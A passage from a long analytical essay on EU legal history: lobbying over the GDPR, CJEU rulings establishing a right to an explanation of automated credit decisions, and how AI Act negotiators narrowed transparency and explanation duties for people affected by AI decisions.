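The two business ideas that entered through the Council became law. Three ideas, two from business and one from trade unions, entered through Parliament alone, and none reached a binding article. In these cases, which institution took up an idea mattered more than who suggested it. Microsoft's test ended up in a recital, as did the right to an explanation. Hildén chose the ideas because he could trace them to lobbyists, so they are not a representative sample of the regulation.

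Fines are an exception to Hildén's conclusion about the Council. The Commission had proposed a maximum of 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, and Parliament 5%. According to Hildén, the Council's penalties were weaker than either, yet the enacted maximum is 4%. Janciute, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Westminster, gives Parliament more credit than Hildén does, arguing that it influenced the outcome and on the whole defended citizens' rights against industry lobbying. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Parliament could have lost most disputes over wording and still won some very important ones.

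Hildén judged closeness by reading the texts. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) computes it by finding the smallest number of edits that turns one document into another. It tests this method on 20 EU laws that a conciliation committee had to settle because Parliament and the Council could not agree in two rounds. For each law, the program compares Parliament's and the Council's versions with each other and with the final text. The institution whose version needed fewer edits to become the final one came closer to getting its way.

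This method is quick and applies the same standard to every law, but it weights important and trivial words equally, so someone still has to decide which changes matter. Changing "shall" to "should" is a single edit, but it can turn an obligation into a recommendation. Moving "an explanation of the decision" from an article to a recital is also a small edit.

### Lobbying of national governments

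The Council's success makes lobbying of national governments especially important, but it is also the least documented. Parliament publishes its members' amendments under their names, and several members leaked the lobby papers they had received. The papers sent to ministers have mostly stayed private. The Parliament of 2013 may therefore look more open to lobbying than the Council partly because outsiders could see more of its work.

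LobbyPlag later obtained more than 11,000 pages of classified Council documents and concluded that most governments wanted to limit privacy rights. According to The Irish Times' *Is data privacy in the EU facing a red alert situation?*, governments rejected the criticism and said they were trying to balance privacy against the needs of businesses and public bodies. Bits of Freedom used freedom of information requests to obtain letters lobbyists had sent to the Dutch government. Nearly all came from organisations that wanted weaker rules, and the government's position resembled theirs in many respects. But the campaigner who analysed the letters, quoted by Hildén, warned that officials might have settled their position before the letters arrived.

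Ireland is another case where similar positions can be misleading. Hildén argues that hosting the European headquarters of American technology companies was decisive for Ireland's position. He also cites press reports of close contacts between Facebook's chief operating officer and the Irish prime minister. Ireland had suggested the limit on safeguards in the article on automated decisions.

This limit affected only decisions authorised by law, such as automated checks for tax fraud, while a social network would normally rely on contract or consent. The Irish proposal was therefore more useful to public authorities than to Facebook, which gives reason to doubt that Facebook had asked for it.

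### The case for closed trilogues

The Council's footnotes on governments' positions stop before the trilogues. The General Court's 2018 judgment in De Capitani's case, on public access to trilogue documents, came two years after the GDPR was adopted, too late to help people follow those negotiations.

Parliament's arguments for secrecy in that case, that disclosure puts pressure on negotiators and that provisional texts can mislead, have some force. Suppose Parliament's negotiators had considered giving up the explanation in return for higher fines. If only that concession had become public, privacy groups would have attacked it before the Council had agreed to the fines. Negotiators who expect such attacks may stop making provisional offers, which would make useful compromises harder to find.

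These arguments justify secrecy only while negotiations continue, and they are weaker if some outsiders learn about the talks anyway. A trade association with good contacts in a ministry may hear about a draft compromise in time to object, while a small campaign group has to wait for the published table. Albrecht later wrote that industry's meeting requests had filled members' diaries and that consumer groups often failed to reach them. He was a party to the dispute, but his account suggests that closed talks would not have shut out industry and consumer groups equally.

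### Lobbying and the right to an explanation

There is better evidence of lobbying on another clause. Under the Commission's article on consent, a person's consent did not count if there was a "significant imbalance" between her and the organisation using her data, as there may be between an employee and her employer. Amazon and eBay sent members of Parliament wording that would remove or weaken this protection, and Harbour and several others proposed it word for word, according to Open Rights Group. Parliament's position dropped the protection, a change other business groups had also requested. The Council also removed it from the article but left a weaker version in the recitals, as Hildén reports. Some members may already have agreed with the companies, but the documents at least connect the companies' request to the amendments and the result.

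The outcome for the right to an explanation is on record, but its cause is not. Lobbying is a plausible cause, because companies had reasons to prefer the Council's recital and the American Chamber of Commerce had already tried to replace the whole article. However, Parliament added the right after the lobbying that LobbyPlag documented in early 2013. Any requests about the explanation would probably have gone to national ministries in 2014 and 2015, and few governments' correspondence from those years has become public.

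## Courts and the GDPR recital, 2016 to 2025

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU nevertheless held that people can demand an explanation of an automated decision. It based this right on Article 15(1)(h), which gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars had argued about that phrase and the recital since 2016.

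### The scholars' dispute

The claim that the GDPR contains a right to explanation spread through a paper that two Oxford researchers wrote for computer scientists. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) predicted that the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They first relied on recital 71, but in a later version they relied instead on Articles 13 and 14, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Their best argument is that any adequate explanation has to show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that a person can find out which features counted most, or whether the software is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. They said little about why the law required such an explanation.

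Wachter and colleagues replied that the claim confused a general description of a system with an explanation of a particular decision. Suppose a phone company's software gives an applicant 5 points for each year at her current address, up to 30, and 30 more for a clean payment record. It rejects anyone with fewer than 50. Before anyone applies, the company can announce that it looks at address and payment history and that a low score may lead to a refusal. After rejecting a woman with a clean record who moved two years ago, it can also tell her that she scored 40 and lost 20 points on her address.

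According to Wachter and colleagues, the GDPR entitles people only to a general description of how an automated decision system works, which they call a "right to be informed". Besides their arguments about timing and the status of recitals, they had a strong textual argument. Articles 13 and 14 refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the right to contest a decision, so nothing in the wording connects that right with the information people receive. Article 15 was harder to fit with their view, because a person can request access at any time, including after a refusal. They accepted that this made a right to an explanation of the decision plausible at first glance, but rejected it because the article's wording is forward-looking.

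Edwards and Veale are also sceptical in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018). They describe Article 22 as mainly a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision, and call the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash of texts" that countries might interpret differently.

Selbst and Powles published the most influential defence of the right in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They agreed that nobody could derive the right from Article 22 alone, but thought both sides had neglected the word "meaningful". They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training. Their proposed test was what she can do with the information, such as contesting the decision or working out whether she has a discrimination claim. The rejected phone customer can do little if she is told only that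 address history counts, but if she learns that she lost 20 points for it, she can check whether the company recorded the wrong moving date.

Selbst and Powles also challenged the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same inputs. If the phone company published its whole points table, any customer could calculate her own score, so a complete explanation of the system would also explain each decision. Wachter and colleagues accept this for simple models that a company fully discloses.

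This objection is weaker than it looks, because neither side believed that the GDPR requires complete disclosure. A company could comply with a law by giving an accurate general description that leaves out what a rejected customer needs. The argument from purpose is more persuasive, because Article 22 gives people a right to contest decisions, and they can hardly use it without knowing the reasons.

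### The authorities' guidelines of 2018

The national data protection authorities addressed the question in guidelines they adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, three months before the GDPR began to apply. Each side could find support in them. The authorities told companies to find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, in enough detail for people to understand the reasons for it. But in the passage on access requests, they described Article 15 as covering the envisaged consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". There they asked only for general information, such as the factors considered and their weight "on an aggregate level", so the phone company could have complied by stating that address and payment history each count for half.

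The authorities refused to accept complexity as an excuse for providing no information, though they did not require companies to disclose the full algorithm. They also warned that a company could not avoid Article 22 by having an employee simply approve whatever the software recommends. The guidelines influenced regulators and companies but did not bind the courts.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

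A person can ask for the logic under Article 15(1)(h) only if someone has made an automated decision about them. This causes difficulty when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender received negative information from SCHUFA and refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

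The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as *SCHUFA*. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that a score meets all three conditions when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

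The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain that logic either, because banks generally do not know it.

This reasoning restored part of what Parliament had lost when negotiators chose "solely" over its "solely or predominantly". A bank's decision may not be solely automated if a clerk reviews the refusal, but no clerk takes part in calculating the credit agency's score, and Article 22 applies to the agency if that score all but determines the outcome. The case concerned two separate companies, however, and the Court did not decide whether Article 22 applies when a bank's clerk approves a recommendation from the bank's own software. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection authority argued for a wide reading. According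 to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* notice, the authority compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make.

The Court settled two other questions that the drafters had left open. It read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. The article also requires national laws that authorise automated decisions to include "suitable measures", but does not specify them. Drawing on recital 71, the Court held that such laws must provide at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to challenge the decision. It omitted, without comment, the right to an explanation, which the recital lists between the last two.

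The *SCHUFA* ruling also depends heavily on the facts of the case. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. A credit agency can therefore accept the judgment and still argue that a particular lender gave its score little weight.

### Dun & Bradstreet: a phone contract for €10 a month

The case that decided the scholars' dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, the agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. Austria's Federal Administrative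 Court ruled against the agency in October 2019, because it had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", which did not allow her to understand how the score was calculated.

The ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new since losing the case. CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the agency's information showed she had very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down as unable to afford €10 a month.

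The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

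The CJEU set out its reasoning on explanation in paragraphs 55 to 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under Article 15(1)(h), the Court reasoned, people subject to automated decisions receive information about the logic mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3) to state their view and contest the outcome (paragraph 55). Those rights would not fully serve their purpose if people could not understand the reasons for a decision before using them (paragraph 56). This reasoning linked the right to information with the right to contest, a link that Wachter and colleagues had found missing from the GDPR's text.

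Recital 71 says that safeguards "should include" a right to obtain an explanation, and the Court concluded from it that a person "must have the right" to one. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result in her case (paragraph 57). The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data (paragraph 58), which a general notice written in advance cannot do.

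A company must enable the person to understand which of her data it used, even when the calculation is complex (paragraph 61). In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that she must also understand how the company used them. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet the duty, since neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The Court cited the authorities' guidelines for the view that companies need not always disclose the full algorithm (paragraph 60).

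Finally, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). The phone company in the earlier example could tell its customer that she would have passed with four years at her address instead of two. She would easily understand this, and the company would not have to reveal its points table.

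The weakness of such an answer is that the company chooses which change to mention. If the software also marked down everyone in a poor district, the company would have to name the postcode among the data used, but it could truthfully say that a longer stay at the same address would have been enough. The customer might then never suspect discrimination, although Selbst and Powles wanted explanations to help people detect it.

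Even so, the CJEU's reasoning is close to theirs. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, cited all three sides of the dispute in his opinion. He referred to Selbst and Powles when he concluded that "meaningful information" must be understood "functionally", and the phrase "genuine right to an explanation" comes from his opinion. He also wanted companies to describe how they weight their criteria and to give people enough information to check that the method led to the result. The Court did not adopt either requirement in those terms, but it held that the agency must explain why the actual assessment of CK differed from the favourable result it had sent her.

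Wachter and colleagues were right that recital 71 is not binding, and the Court used it only to interpret an article, as its 1989 judgment on the German beef trader allows. Their inference that legislators had deliberately made the right to an explanation non-binding played no part in the judgment, because the Court examined the law's wording, context and purpose but not its drafts. A critic could object that the judges revived something the negotiators had declined to put in Article 22, but the Court also had binding text to support its reading. Parliament had put "meaningful" into Article 15, and the Council had put the right to contest into Article 22. Together these provisions supported a right to an explanation that neither institution had written into the final articles.

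### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on secrecy from the start, and Austria's data protection act supported it by excluding access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret. Germany had tried and failed to get a similar exception into Article 15(1)(h) during the Council negotiations.

The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a member state may not decide in advance the outcome of a balancing of interests that must be done case by case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court drew on the warning in recital 63 against withholding all information.

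The company therefore no longer judges its own claim to secrecy, which makes it harder to use the exception to cancel the duty. The Advocate General expected few conflicts, since people are not normally entitled to the algorithm. When a conflict does arise, the applicant has to argue about documents she cannot read. The authority hearing her may also need outside help to understand them, since the Vienna court had needed an expert even to decide what to ask for.

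### The reach of the restored right

The CJEU ruled almost nine years after the GDPR's adoption and nearly seven years after it began to apply. CK had won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later her case went back to Vienna for the court there to decide what the agency still had to tell her. During those years, a company could defend a vague answer with a respectable scholarly argument that it owed nothing more. Selbst and Powles had predicted in 2017 that the first defendant would cite the paper by Wachter and colleagues for this purpose.

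Parliament's 2014 article, read literally, covered only a human reviewer's decision, while the right restored by the CJEU also covers the automated mechanism. But the restored right applies to fewer decisions, because it excludes those that are "predominantly" automated unless a score behind them counts as a decision under *SCHUFA*. A person also has to request the explanation, so she must know or suspect that software assessed her. Only she receives the answer, not other customers, journalists or researchers. The right also depends on the current wording of the GDPR, and the Commission has since proposed amending Articles 12 and 22.

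German courts soon disagreed about how to apply the two judgments. On 4 April 2025, five weeks after *Dun & Bradstreet*, a regional court in Munich dismissed a claim about a credit score. According to the published summary of LG München II (2025), the company did not have to provide information about the logic because there was no automated decision under Article 22, and it could in any case rely on its trade secret. Later that month, the regional court in Bayreuth required a comprehensible account of which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding it (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

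The Bayreuth ruling goes further than the CJEU did by requiring disclosure of the weights. The Munich court's remark on trade secrets is hard to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet* unless a court or authority had first examined the material and balanced the interests. The court's main ground is stronger, because under *SCHUFA* whether there was a decision depends on how strongly the lender relied on the score.

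The Wiesbaden court that had referred *SCHUFA* to Luxembourg sided with the consumer on 19 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The consumer's loan application had failed after SCHUFA scored the applicant at 85.96%. The court found SCHUFA's generic explanation inadequate and required the data protection authority to enforce an individual one. In another case, the regional court in Bremen awarded a man €1,000 in damages after his SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

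The parties in these cases now argue mainly about whether an automated decision took place, rather than whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Rejected applicants often have difficulty proving that one did, because the lender holds the evidence of how much the score mattered.

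## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024: duties owed to people affected by AI decisions

Article 86 of the AI Act, which Parliament added and the negotiators narrowed, gives a right to an explanation of decisions made using AI, including when a person makes the final decision. Under the GDPR, someone who wants an explanation has to show that a computer made the decision, or that whoever made it relied heavily on a computer's score.

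When the GDPR took effect in 2018, the Commission had no plans for a law on AI. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, it later decided to propose one partly because civil society groups demanded binding duties and some companies wanted legal certainty. Its proposal of April 2021 treated AI systems as products. It required providers of high-risk systems to test them, document them and write instructions for the businesses using them (called "deployers" in the final law). It gave almost no rights to the people these businesses made decisions about.

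The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out these two texts and the proposal side by side. Parliament approved the negotiated law on 13 March 2024 (European Parliament, 2024).

| Duty | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Enacted law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision to the person affected | None | None | All high-risk systems | Most listed high-risk uses |
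| Design high-risk systems to be understood | Users can interpret the output | Users can understand the system | Users can understand how it works and explain its decisions | Deployers can interpret the output |
| Tell people that a high-risk system helps decide about them | None | None | Yes, with details | Yes, with the details in a recital |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | None | None | Nearly all deployers of listed systems | Public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance |
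| Register in a public database | Providers | Providers, public authorities | Providers, public authorities, the largest platforms | Providers, public authorities |
| Register police and migration systems | In public | No | In public | In a non-public section |
| Disclose chatbots and deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more detail | Yes, with machine-readable marks |

### From Article 68c to Article 86

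According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrongful decisions, and its documentation rules to help people seek redress for the rest. Parliament disagreed and wrote a right to an explanation into a new Article 68c. The European Disability Forum objected in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* statement that Parliament had limited the right to high-risk systems.

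The negotiators kept the article from Parliament's text (EUR-Lex) but changed nearly every clause in the enacted version (AI Act Service Desk).

| Clause | Article 68c, Parliament | Article 86, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All high-risk systems | High-risk systems listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Harm, as the person sees it | Health, safety, fundamental rights, "socio-economic well-being", any other right under the Act | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
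| Content | The system's role, the "main parameters" of the decision, the "related input data" | The system's role, the "main elements" of the decision |
| Exceptions in other laws | Only if necessary, proportionate and respectful of the essence of fundamental rights | Only if they comply with EU law |
| Overlap with the GDPR | Both rights apply | Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the right |

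Annex III is the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under Parliament's text, a patient could have asked a hospital to explain a treatment decision that relied on diagnostic software regulated as a medical device, but Article 86 does not cover that software. People lose much less from the exception for critical infrastructure, because a system that manages gas pipelines is rarely used to make decisions about individuals.

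The shorter list of harms probably makes little difference in most cases, since a person need only consider her fundamental rights affected, and these include the right to work and the right not to be discriminated against. The new wording on exceptions matters even less, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already requires restrictions on rights to be necessary and proportionate.

Dropping the input data is a bigger loss, because AI systems can rely on facts that people wouldn't expect to matter. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) gives the example of dog ownership, which correlates with lower creditworthiness. A rejected borrower would be unlikely to challenge the use of this fact unless the lender disclosed it.

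The last revisions strengthened the right slightly. *Article 68c* (2024) reproduces the version that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024. That version already had the narrower scope and content, but it gave people only a right to "request" an explanation, whereas the enacted article gives them a right to "obtain" one. The enacted text also replaced "and" with "or" in the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which a deployer could have read as requiring harm to all three.

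The rule on overlap mostly decides which law a person has to use. The person affected by a fully automated decision relies on the GDPR right that the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet*, while Article 86 can apply if a human made the decision with the help of AI. AlgoSoc, writing before that judgment, thought Article 86 added little where the GDPR applied but could fill a considerable gap elsewhere, such as when officials use software to select benefit claimants for a fraud investigation. Article 86 can also cover decisions made without personal data, which are outside the GDPR.

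Article 86 applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, with no minimum degree of automation, so it covers much of what Parliament lost when the GDPR's negotiators rejected its phrase "solely or predominantly". However, recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, which deployers can cite to argue that Article 86 does not apply when a system only contributed to a decision. A court could answer that "mainly" does not appear in the article, but "on the basis of" is vague enough for the recital to influence how judges read it.

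### A rejected job applicant

Suppose 300 people apply for a job. The employer's software scores their CVs, and a recruiter reads every CV alongside its score before choosing 20 people to interview. One applicant ranks 140th because the software missed a part-time job and recorded three years of unemployment.

Under Parliament's text, the employer would have had to tell her that the software scored her CV and the recruiter used the score, that gaps in employment counted heavily, and that the data included a three-year gap. She would have noticed at once that the gap was a mistake. Under Article 86, the employer has to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. An answer like "other candidates had more continuous experience" might be enough, and she could easily take it as a fair judgement of her career.

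The loss of the input data makes the mistake harder to find. She can still find it by asking for her personal data under the GDPR, but she would have to make a second request, and the employer has no duty to tell her that the two answers are related.

If the recruiter had read only the 20 highest-scoring CVs, the software alone would have eliminated the applicant. She could then argue that this was an automated decision under the GDPR and demand to know which of her data the software used. The employer might reply that the recruiter made the real decision, but then Article 86 would apply again, so an employer that uses high-risk software can't easily escape both laws.

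### What deployers can explain

The employer in this example probably bought the software. The employer can only pass on what it knows, so the right to an explanation also depends on Article 13, which sets out what providers must enable deployers to understand.

The Commission wanted systems transparent enough for users to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately", while Parliament wanted users to "reasonably understand the system's functioning". Parliament's text would have required providers to use all available technical means, judged by the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. Users would have needed to know in general how the system works and what data it processes, so that they could explain its decisions under Article 68c.

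The recruiter can interpret a score of 40 out of 100 if she knows that it means a poor predicted match. But she also needs to know something about how the software works before she can tell an applicant why it gave that score.

The enacted Article 13 returned to the Commission's formula and dropped the link to the right to an explanation. It kept one of Parliament's additions in a weaker form, requiring the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider can comply by stating truthfully that this capacity is small. The deployer still owes an explanation under Article 86, but the system it bought may provide little of the information needed to give one.

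Technical feasibility partly justifies this change. Dirutigliano and Baldini describe some systems as "intrinsically" opaque, meaning too complex even for their developers to understand. However, Parliament had already limited the duty it proposed to what was reasonable and technically available. It had also loosened the Commission's requirements for the instructions, so that they needed to be complete only "to the extent possible". The negotiators could have kept Parliament's link between the two articles without requiring anything technically impossible.

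### Notices and impact assessments

People rarely ask for an explanation if they do not know AI was involved. Parliament therefore required deployers to inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The notice had to include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

The enacted Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people only that a high-risk system is in use. The other details moved to recital 93, which says that deployers "should" provide them. The GDPR's negotiators had likewise moved the right to an explanation into a recital. Neither cost nor secrecy is a convincing reason for the change to the AI Act's notice, because telling people about a right takes only a sentence and reveals no trade secret.

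Employees lost more than job applicants did. Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before introducing a high-risk system. Under Article 26(7) of the final Act, employers only have to inform the representatives and the workers affected.

Parliament also proposed a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which deployers would describe whom a system might harm and how they would prevent that harm. Nearly every deployer of a system listed in Annex III would have had to complete one before first using the system. Larger deployers would also have had to notify the regulator and give equality bodies, consumer agencies and similar groups six weeks to comment. A deployer without a detailed plan for reducing the risks would not have been allowed to use the system.

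Article 27 limits the duty to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen CVs has no such duty. Deployers covered by the article must still describe what they will do if the risks materialise, but the enacted law drops the ban on using a system without a plan. Consultation moved to recital 96, under which deployers "could" involve affected groups.

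Deployers send the results of their assessments to the regulator, and public authorities also publish a summary in the EU database. A bank therefore sends the assessment of its credit-scoring system to the regulator but not to its customers. This still goes further than the Commission's proposal, which contained no such duty.

### How a provider can leave the high-risk category

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the Commission's proposal, every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the enacted law lets a provider decide that its own system is not, if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet one of four conditions:

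- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing a person's assessment, unless someone properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

If a provider uses this exception, Article 13 no longer applies to its system, and deployers owe people no notice, impact assessment or explanation under the Act. The negotiators could produce this result without changing those articles, so a reader who compared only the transparency articles would miss it.

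Both the Council and Parliament wanted a filter that would exempt some AI systems. A 2022 Council paper shows governments discussing an exception for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, leaving the Commission to define the term later. The Council's general approach included this exception, which Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) lists among the changes that made the text friendlier to business.

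Parliament's filter was broader in one respect, because a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, rather than by default. But a provider that wanted to use the exception would have to notify the regulator and give its reasons, and the regulator would have three months to object. Providers that misclassified a system and released it before the three months ended would face fines.

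In 2023 the presidency of the Council of the European Union proposed a compromise that combined both approaches. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but providers would assess for themselves whether their systems qualified for an exception under three criteria, later four. The same item in the Council's note covers changes to the article on registration and a new section in the annex on the database.

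This link suggests why providers must register a system to use the exception. Parliament's system would have required regulators to review a potentially large number of notifications within a deadline. Self-assessment avoids this work, but without a register, nobody outside the company would know that an exempted system existed. Under Articles 6(4) and 49(2), the provider must document its assessment and register the system, stating which condition it relies on and briefly summarizing its reasons. Regulators, journalists and competitors can then look for doubtful claims. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it, with simplified content, in their 2026 deal, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

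There is a good case for some kind of filter. Some hiring software only converts CVs into a standard format, and explaining its role would not help a rejected applicant. AlgoSoc accepts that exceptions are needed to avoid pointless paperwork but warns that they may be "devils in disguise", because companies can use them to keep risky systems out of the category.

The negotiators limited this danger by always treating systems that profile people as high-risk. Software that scores applicants or borrowers profiles them, so its provider cannot use the exception. The difficult cases are tools that influence a decision without clearly profiling anyone, such as a program that summarises asylum interviews for an official. Its provider could describe the summary as preparatory even if the official reads nothing else.

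The definition of AI also affects every duty. The Commission's definition included statistical methods in general. The Council limited it to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The enacted definition differs from both, and recital 12 excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. A simple points table for credit applications may therefore fall outside the AI Act, although it can still produce an automated decision under the GDPR.

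### Police and migration exceptions

Governments obtained their widest exception in Article 2. The Commission had proposed excluding only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council extended the exclusion to defence and national security, as "a number of Member States" wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. The enacted law keeps this extension, so none of the Act's transparency duties apply to a system used exclusively for those purposes.

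The institutions disagreed over how the public database should cover AI systems used by police and migration authorities. The Commission wanted a public entry for every system listed in Annex III and withheld only the instructions for use for those authorities' systems. The Council exempted police and migration systems from registration. Parliament wanted public entries for these systems and also required the authorities to register their use.

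Article 49(4) requires providers and authorities to register these systems, but in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can read. Unlike public entries, these entries leave out the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment. If a provider has declared a police system not high-risk, the entry also omits the provider's reasons, so a regulator has to request them.

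Secrecy can be justified for some police tools, since a suspect who knows how a system works may be able to avoid it. The Commission's draft had already dealt with this risk by withholding the instructions. A public entry stating that a police force uses a certain product to assess evidence would be much less useful to a criminal than those instructions. The case for secrecy is weaker still for systems that help officials examine asylum claims, because the applicants are not suspects and have a strong interest in knowing that such a system exists.

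The duty to notify affected people also has an exception for law enforcement. Article 26(11) refers to the EU directive on police data, which lets national laws delay, restrict or omit information. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The Commission's and Parliament's texts had no police exception to this duty, but the Council added one, and Article 50 includes it.

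Parliament strengthened the public part of the database. The Commission's draft required a description of each system's purpose, and Parliament added the system's logic and the data it processes. The final law kept both additions in a basic form. Parliament also wanted the largest online platforms to register their use of high-risk systems, which the final law does not require. But Parliament deleted the requirement to publish instructions for use, which the negotiators restored for systems outside policing and migration.

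### Chatbots and deepfakes

The duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid them by classifying its system as not high-risk. All three institutions wanted people to be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Parliament also wanted people to be told, where relevant, who is responsible for decisions and how to object to them. The negotiators dropped these details but required the notice to be clear and to appear no later than the first interaction.

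Parliament's rule on deepfakes was partly narrower than the Commission's. It covered only content that showed people, without their consent, doing or saying things they had not done or said. A fake picture of an explosion at an empty building would not have needed a label. The enacted law's definition again covers objects, places and events, but the law omits Parliament's requirement that the label name the creator whenever possible.

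The trilogue added a requirement that providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. ChatGPT was released six days before the Council adopted its general approach. The growing use of such systems during the negotiations probably explains why these duties expanded while others shrank.

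### Gains, losses and fines

Compared with the Commission's proposal, people affected by AI decisions gained a right to an explanation, notice that AI is being used and, in some sectors, an impact assessment, all of which came from Parliament. The main losses came from the filter that exempts some systems from the high-risk rules, which both Parliament and the Council wanted, and from the secrecy of police and migration entries in the EU database, which came from the Council's side. Compared with Parliament's position, almost every duty to affected people was weakened, and only the duty to label AI-generated content grew substantially. Parliament nevertheless approved the final law by 523 votes to 46, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

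The AI Act trilogues are better documented than the GDPR's. A Council of the European Union note from before the fifth trilogue in December 2023 includes the fourth column, which contains draft agreements on most articles up to Article 55.

The negotiators also weakened the right to an explanation through the article on fines. Parliament's text set a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for violating any duty that had no higher fine of its own, including Article 68c. The enacted Article 99 raises the standard maximum to €15 million or 3%, but only for the articles it lists, which include Articles 26 and 50 but not Articles 27 and 86. Member states must set the penalties for those last two themselves, so the penalty for refusing to explain a decision can differ between countries. A person who gets no answer can complain to the regulator under Article 85. Parliament's text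 would also have let them sue a regulator that ignored the complaint for three months, but the final law leaves that to national rules.

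## The EU AI Act, 2022 to 2024: disclosure by makers of general-purpose models

The high-risk rules in the AI Act apply to particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so the Commission's proposal of April 2021 barely addressed it. A company that built hiring software on a language model would have had to document the system. The model's developer would have had no disclosure duty, although only the developer knew what data it had used to train the model.

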